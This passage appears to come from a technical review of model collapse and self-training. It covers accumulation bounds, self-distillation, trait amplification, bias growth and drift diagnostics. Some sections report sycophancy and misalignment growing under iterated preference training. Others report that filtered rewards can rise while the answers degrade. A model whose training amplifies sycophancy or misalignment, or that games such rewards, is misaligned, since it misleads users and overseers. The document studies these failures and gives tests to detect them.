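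The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which generated data replaced the old data but grew to the same size. The models still got worse, but more slowly, so both the amount of data and keeping the original data mattered. Accumulation was less effective for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

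Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with an analysis of linear models. When each round's data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. When the data accumulate, the data from round i are only 1/i of the total, and the error they add shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The total error therefore stays below 1.65 times the error of the first fit, however many rounds there are.

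*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives a similar bound for the bell curve. If training starts with n real values and keeps all the data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times the original, which is 98% for n = 100.

A bounded error can still be permanent, because generated data cannot correct a mistake in the original sample. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of all the data. The estimates converge to the truth only if the sum of these products grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%, and nobody has to know which examples are real. But convergence slows when more than half of each batch is generated, and becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero.

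These theories don't account for the fact that when targets depend on the model, some of the accumulated labels will be out of date. Pooling comparisons across rounds worked well in iterated RLHF because a judge's preference between two responses remains valid after the policy changes. An old "I don't know" label, however, may no longer match what the model knows.

### How a model's own leanings take over

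Linguists use the term iterated learning for a chain in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of idealised learners who follow Bayes' rule ends up reflecting what the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any data.

Suppose each learner starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that a verb is regular. It hears one example from the previous speaker, which matches that speaker's belief 80% of the time, and updates its odds. It then picks a belief at random according to those odds and produces an example for the next learner. If the first speaker is certain that the verb is irregular, we calculate that the chance a learner treats it as regular is 48% after one generation, 63% after two and 68% after three. The chance then settles at 70%, the learners' starting estimate, regardless of what the first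 speaker believed.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for similar effects in two 7-billion-parameter language models. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages generated by the latest model. They measured compositionality, or how systematically a sentence's form follows its meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When training began with artificially regular text, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so the evidence for an initial rise is weaker in that case.

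Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest on comprehension tasks sustained compositionality, but keeping a random 70% did not. Guo, Wu and Yiu see this as evidence that language needs pressure to communicate as well as to be easy to learn. A simpler explanation is that the larger model supplied an external signal.

### Distilling the same predictions again

Repeated training can also narrow a model when chance plays no part. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse a model that fits a curve to labeled points and then uses its own predictions as the labels for the next fit. Each fit includes regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler curves. If the curve is a sum of components, each fit multiplies a component by

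d / (c + d),

where c is the strength of the regularisation and d measures how easily the model can represent that component.

With c fixed at 0.1 for simplicity, a component with d = 1 keeps 91% of its size after one fit and 62% after five. A component with d = 0.1 keeps 50% after one fit and 3% after five. A few rounds can therefore help by removing noise, but further rounds also remove real detail, until the curve collapses to zero. A larger sample would not prevent this, because the penalty causes the shrinkage.

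In this version of self-distillation, the teacher has no privileged information. The methods that show the teacher a worked solution add new information every round, so the theorem does not predict they will collapse.

### Do traits grow when a model copies itself?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on its own outputs exaggerates its traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone that they call bliss. In each cycle, the latest model wrote new examples, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score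 was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

Most traits persisted or faded. When the models wrote and learned from documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. In chat training, superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing with 26. Larger datasets mainly made traits last. For example, bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 responses per cycle.

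The researchers then repeated the chat settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that started from the same first trained model, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they retrained the first model too, amplification recurred in only one of 170 runs. The effect is probably less fragile than that result suggests, because many of the retrained models had little to amplify. A difference of two examples could determine whether a model acquired hopelessness at all.

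When traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated. The most superstitiously optimistic model wrote almost nothing but emojis. These results are reassuring about large, sudden amplification, but a 15-point threshold could miss slow growth, and each trait had only 12 test questions.

### Why preference training was the exception

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the previous model's responses as better than the original model's, as if users always preferred the newer version. They then continued training the previous model instead of starting again. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only slightly. The responses mostly stayed coherent, but their sentences became shorter.

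Restarting from the original model in each cycle almost eliminated the amplification. But continuing from the previous model was not enough to cause it, since a model continually trained on its own documents, without preference pairs, showed no amplification.

Our rough calculation shows why the combination matters. Let g be how far a trait's log-odds in the current model are above those in the original model. A perfect copy keeps the gap at g. Preference training pushes the model away from the original, so we assume it adds kg to the gap the model starts with. A model that continues from the previous one then ends at g + kg, while one that restarts from the original ends at kg. For the table, we assume that k = 0.5 and that the trait appears in 5% of the original model's responses and 12.5% of the first trained model's.

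| Training in each cycle | Gap multiplied by | Responses with the trait after four more cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 1 | 12.5% |
| Preferences, restarting from the original | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Preferences, continuing from the previous model | 1.5 | 89% |

If k were above 1, restarting would not prevent amplification. This may be why amplification still occurred with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, though only until the second cycle. Progressive misalignment grew differently, because the cue could shift the teacher again at every step.

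### A gender gap that widened

A bias can also grow without preference pairs. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on professional biographies. In each of five rounds, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens and then trained on the results. They measured how differently it recognised the same professions in men's and women's biographies. This gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 when each round continued training the model from the previous round.

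The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the same rounds, so the damage extended beyond fairness. Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but the researchers measured it on each round's training data, which the model had largely written itself, so the improvement does not show that the model got better.

When each round restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the gap jumped to 17.51 in the first round and then varied between 14.15 and 18.34. Apart from that first jump, this resembles the idempotence result. But restarting was not always better. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the final gap was 18.90 with restarts and 13.45 without. By then, the continually trained model had lost much of its ability to recognise professions, which may have reduced the gap.

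### Drift that comes from the sampler

Masked diffusion language models fill in several missing tokens at once, choosing each independently. This can produce a mismatch between two tokens that should always match. The generated text therefore differs from what the model has learned, and a model trained on it will drift even if it fits that text perfectly.

In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) trained two such models on their own answers to school mathematics problems for four rounds. When LLaDA-8B filled in tokens at random positions, its first end-of-answer token moved from an average position of 199.4 to 47.0, while more text continued after it. In the first round, learning error moved this token 51.6 positions earlier, and filling in several tokens at once moved it another 48.3, so better training could have prevented at most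 about half of that round's change.

### What fresh data and selection can prevent

Han also works out how real data limit this kind of drift. Suppose a property has a value of 1 in real data, each round of self-training multiplies it by m, and a share λ of every training set is real. In a simple linear model, the property settles at

λ / (1 − (1 − λ) · m),

provided that (1 − λ) · m is below 1. Han derives this for links between tokens that weaken over time, where m is below 1. We have extended it to properties that grow.

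| Multiplier per round (m) | No real data | 10% real data | 50% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Falls to 0 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 2 |

A small share of real data can therefore stop a slow decline but not come close to stopping a strong amplifier. The formula also assumes that the model learns its training data accurately. In Han's experiment, half of each training set was made up of answers the original model had written one token at a time, which stood in for real data. The end token still moved to position 60.8 and had not settled when the experiment ended.

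Selecting which outputs to train on can amplify or limit the changes caused by repeated training. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, always choosing the newer model's responses made traits grow. In the iterated-learning experiment, having a larger model choose the passages preserved their structure. When Han used a more practical way of filling in tokens and kept only correct answers, LLaDA's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.2% to 65.2%, whereas without the filter it fell to 50.1%. But the answers became even more alike than without the filter, because they were selected only for correctness.

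The same filter failed when the model filled in tokens at random positions. Measured accuracy rose from 13.5% to 21.7%, but the first end token still moved to position 48.0. The filter checked the model's entire output, and almost all the correct answers came after that token. When Han scored only the text before it, accuracy fell from 12.9% to 1.6%.

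## How to test whether targets are stale or drifting

Training a model on its own filtered answers can raise its measured accuracy while the answers themselves deteriorate, as happened with the masked diffusion models. A developer who suspects such a problem has to find out whether the targets are out of date, whether the model is reinforcing its own errors, or whether its behaviour is changing in ways the targets don't specify. We devised the procedure below by combining controls that different researchers have used separately.

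### Relabelling the same items

1. Choose about 1,000 training items at random and save their targets, along with the snapshot that produced them.
2. Partway through training, recompute those targets with the current model, keeping the prompts, number of samples and sampling settings the same. Count how many changed.
3. Recompute the targets from the old snapshot and count how many differ from the first set. The weights are identical, so chance explains all of these changes.
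4. Probe the current model a second time and count the chance changes there too.

| Method | What to recompute | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention tuning | The label for each question | A switch between the answer and "I don't know" |
| Self-distillation | The self-teacher's probabilities on a saved set of responses | The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities |
| Consistency training and self-critique | The target response | A different final answer, or a switch between refusing and complying |
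| Self-voting | The majority answer | A different winner |
| Self-judging | The grades for a saved set of responses | A different top-graded response |

For a reward model, the developer instead has to collect new judgements and compare the model's accuracy on old and new responses.

### How many labels change by chance

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each question and labels the question "known" if at least five are correct. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of a "known" label is

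q = Σ C(10, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 5 to 10,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are correct. Two independent probes disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For p = 0.5,

q = (252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.623,

and 2 × 0.623 × 0.377 = 0.47.

| Model's success rate | Chance of a "known" label | Chance that two probes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
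| 30% | 15% | 26% |
| 50% | 62% | 47% |
| 70% | 95% | 9% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | Under 0.1% |

Which questions get noisy labels depends on the labelling rule. If one correct answer in eight is enough for a positive label, the noisiest questions are those with a success rate of about 8%, where two probes disagree half the time.

Let D be the share of targets that differ between the snapshot and the current model, and let N₀ and N₁ be the shares that differ between two probes of the snapshot and two probes of the current model. The change that chance does not explain is

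excess = D − (N₀ + N₁) / 2.

Subtracting only the snapshot's noise can hide stale labels. Suppose the success rate on a group of questions rises from 50% to 90%. About 37.7% of their labels will change, which is less than the 47.0% that change by chance between two probes of the snapshot. Subtracting the average of the snapshot's and the current model's noise rates, 23.5%, leaves an excess of 14.2 percentage points. For a single item, the expected excess is (q₁ − q₀)², where q₀ and q₁ are the chances of a "known" label from the old and current models, so it is zero only if that chance has not changed.

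Suppose 180 of 1,000 labels change between the snapshot and the current model, 120 change between repeat probes of the snapshot, and 80 change between repeat probes of the current model. The repeat probes average 100 changes, so the excess between models is 80 labels, or 8%. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the change is clearly real. With only 100 items, it would be about 4.4 points, and the same 8% excess could easily be noise.

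The excess describes the sample as a whole, so to find which labels are stale, the developer can probe the changed questions again with about 100 samples each. A question with a 30% success rate would then almost never reach 50 correct answers. A question that the model gets right exactly half the time would still flip in about half of all pairs of probes, so it is better to leave such questions out of training than to keep relabelling them.

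A changed target can also be an improvement. If some items have checked answers, the developer should count how many majority votes changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The relabelling test cannot detect a wrong target that never changed.

### Four runs that separate the causes

To find out whether changing targets do any harm, the developer can train four copies of the starting model on the same items in the same order, varying only the source of the targets:

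- **Frozen:** the starting model computes them once.
- **Refreshed:** the current model recomputes them at regular intervals.
- **Unrelated:** a different model of similar ability computes them.
- **External:** they come from checked answers, test results or human judgements.

All four runs need to use the same amount of compute, which matching the number of updates does not guarantee. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 50 updates on the same 3,200 mathematics problems with two methods. Self-distillation took 0.66 GPU hours and GRPO took 114, mostly because GRPO samples several long responses per problem. A simple way to equalise compute for the frozen run is to recompute its targets on the same schedule as the refreshed run, but not train on them. The recomputed targets also supply the data for the relabelling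 test.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The refreshed run beats the frozen run, mainly on items whose targets changed | Staleness |
| The refreshed run's own reward rises while its accuracy on checked answers falls, and the frozen and external runs hold up | Feedback |
| A behaviour that no target mentions moves steadily in one direction | Drift |
| All four runs get worse in the same way | The training settings, such as the learning rate |
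| Only the run with unrelated targets gets worse | Imitation of another model |

If drift appears only in the run with refreshed targets, feedback is probably causing it, as in progressive misalignment. If the run with frozen targets drifts too, ordinary training may be enough to cause it, as when Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on its own saved responses.

The first row of the table is ambiguous because refreshed targets can also perform better by making a useful new behavior more common, as they did with longer reasoning in mathematics. An extra run can help, in which the developer takes a late checkpoint from the frozen run, recomputes the targets once and freezes them again. This removes the staleness without letting feedback build up over repeated rounds. To test for feedback, the developer can freeze the targets partway through a refreshed run, which should stop any feedback. Freezing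 the teacher in this way prevented collapse in the chemistry experiments.

### What matched runs have shown

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares refreshed targets with external ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as targets and once with correct answers. At first, training on votes worked as well or better. Then the reward from voting kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell, which is the pattern that indicates feedback. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable ones, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

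A small pilot run might not have shown the collapse. In the same study, none of the three random seeds collapsed within 600 steps when training on 32 problems, but all three did when training on 512.

Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that training on more problems slows the learning of separate answers and gives a shared preference for one answer more time to take over. Ding's explanation is that some of a model's parameters affect only one problem, while others, such as those that produce this preference, affect all of them. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, but the shared ones receive the signal from every problem.

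In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared influence, N is the number of problems, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With λ = 0.1, we calculate that collapse would take about 500 problems if the model initially gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, but about 4,500 if it gave it 73% of the time. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the theory's numerical predictions for the network were poorly calibrated.

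Self-distillation also needs a control that tests whether the privileged information matters. Li and colleagues gave some teachers a solution to an unrelated problem. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, five models averaged 48.6% accuracy after training with the right solutions and 48.5% with unrelated ones, both about a point below the untrained models. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher was given correct final answers, and to 42.2% when its teacher was given wrong ones. An improvement after self-distillation therefore does not show that the student learned from the information given to its teacher.

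### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign Li and colleagues found was that the student's token entropy rose together with the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's weights. They compared two self-distillation runs with 4-billion-parameter models. One run started from a model they had already trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the other started from the released Qwen3-4B. The first four rows give averages over steps 1 to 10 and steps 91 to 100.

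| Measure | Run that collapsed | Run that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Student's token entropy | 0.41 → 1.29 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Gradient norm | 0.35 → 0.86 | 0.39 → 0.18 |
| KL(teacher ‖ student) | 0.047 → 0.215 | 0.137 → 0.329 |
| Training loss | −0.001 → −0.029 | −0.009 → −0.020 |
| Accuracy before and after training | 33.7% → 3.5% | 62.3% → 57.9% |

The loss can be negative because the method caps each token's contribution. It improved in both runs, and the divergence from the teacher ended higher in the run that did not collapse. Entropy and gradient norm did differ between the runs, but the run where both fell still lost 4.4 points of accuracy. The researchers conclude that "no single trace reliably predicts final performance". Two runs are also too few to set an alarm threshold.

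Entropy can rise or fall before a failure. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the entropy of self-distilled models collapsed when training minimised KL(student ‖ teacher) or continually copied the student into the teacher. An alarm for self-distillation should therefore trigger on large entropy changes in either direction.

Combining several measures may work better than watching one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn part of their reward for accurate predictions. Its rule gives a warning only when entropy has declined and the prediction score and the length are both near their maximum. The researchers set the thresholds on four runs that had collapsed, then tested the rule on others. It gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before three further collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. The rule depends on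 a reward that most methods do not use, so most developers would have to build and test an equivalent. Response length can also give a warning, as the gated method for refreshing teachers assumes.

### Why a failing run can look healthy

Agreement, training reward and entropy are all computed from the model's own outputs, so none of them shows whether its answers are right. In self-voting, agreement and reward are nearly the same measure, and both reach their maximum when the model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

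In self-distillation, the teacher and student are copies of the same model, and they agree on most tokens because most tokens are easy to predict. High agreement therefore doesn't show that training will help. Before training, the copies' most likely tokens matched at 92.3% of positions for both OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Li and colleagues found that training then raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's by 9.6 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, the copies agreed 95.0% of the time, and training reduced accuracy from 80.6% to zero.

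Token entropy can look healthy even when a model's solutions lack variety, as in the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) found a larger gap in variety between self-distillation and GRPO on the same science questions with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Self-distillation gave a pass@1 of 69.1% and a pass@16 of 75.5%, compared with 62.0% and 84.0% for GRPO. The paper's Qwen3-8B figures also compare two separately trained models, although Robert and Qader's review presents them as a change during self-distillation.

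The science questions were multiple choice, which makes pass@16 harder to interpret. A model guessing at random among four options would get 99% of questions right at least once in 16 attempts, so some of GRPO's advantage may reflect more varied guessing. The researchers' path-finding task gives better evidence, with self-distilled models solving almost none of the test graphs that required less common routes.

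Tracking how often the model gives each answer can also miss a failure. Ding added a bonus for spreading answers evenly, which stopped the small Transformer from giving every problem the same answer. The model then collapsed in another way unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still suffered.

### A checklist for a training run

1. **Keep some externally labelled items out of training and out of every target.** With 170 questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points. That is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.
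2. **Report pass@k as well as average accuracy.** Use questions that need a written answer where possible, and compare the result with the untrained model and with a run that used external targets.
3. **Run the same safety tests before and after training, and at checkpoints in between.** Include harmful requests that were not in the training data. If a model complies with none of 100 requests, its true compliance rate could still be about 3%. For abstention tuning, also check for over-refusal on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.
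4. **Test for at least as long as the planned run, with the full set of questions.** Li and colleagues saw accuracy generally decline over 300 steps of self-distillation, and the voting runs with the most stable settings took about 1,000 steps to collapse.
5. **Use at least three training seeds, and repeat the evaluation with several sampling seeds.** The pass@8 of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B was 59.2%, 55.0% and 61.7% in three evaluations. On a competition with 30 questions, Robert and Qader report that changing only the sampling seed can move a score by up to 15 points.
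6. **Repeat the main comparison on a second model family.** Robert and Qader note that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that researchers did not find in Llama or OLMo.
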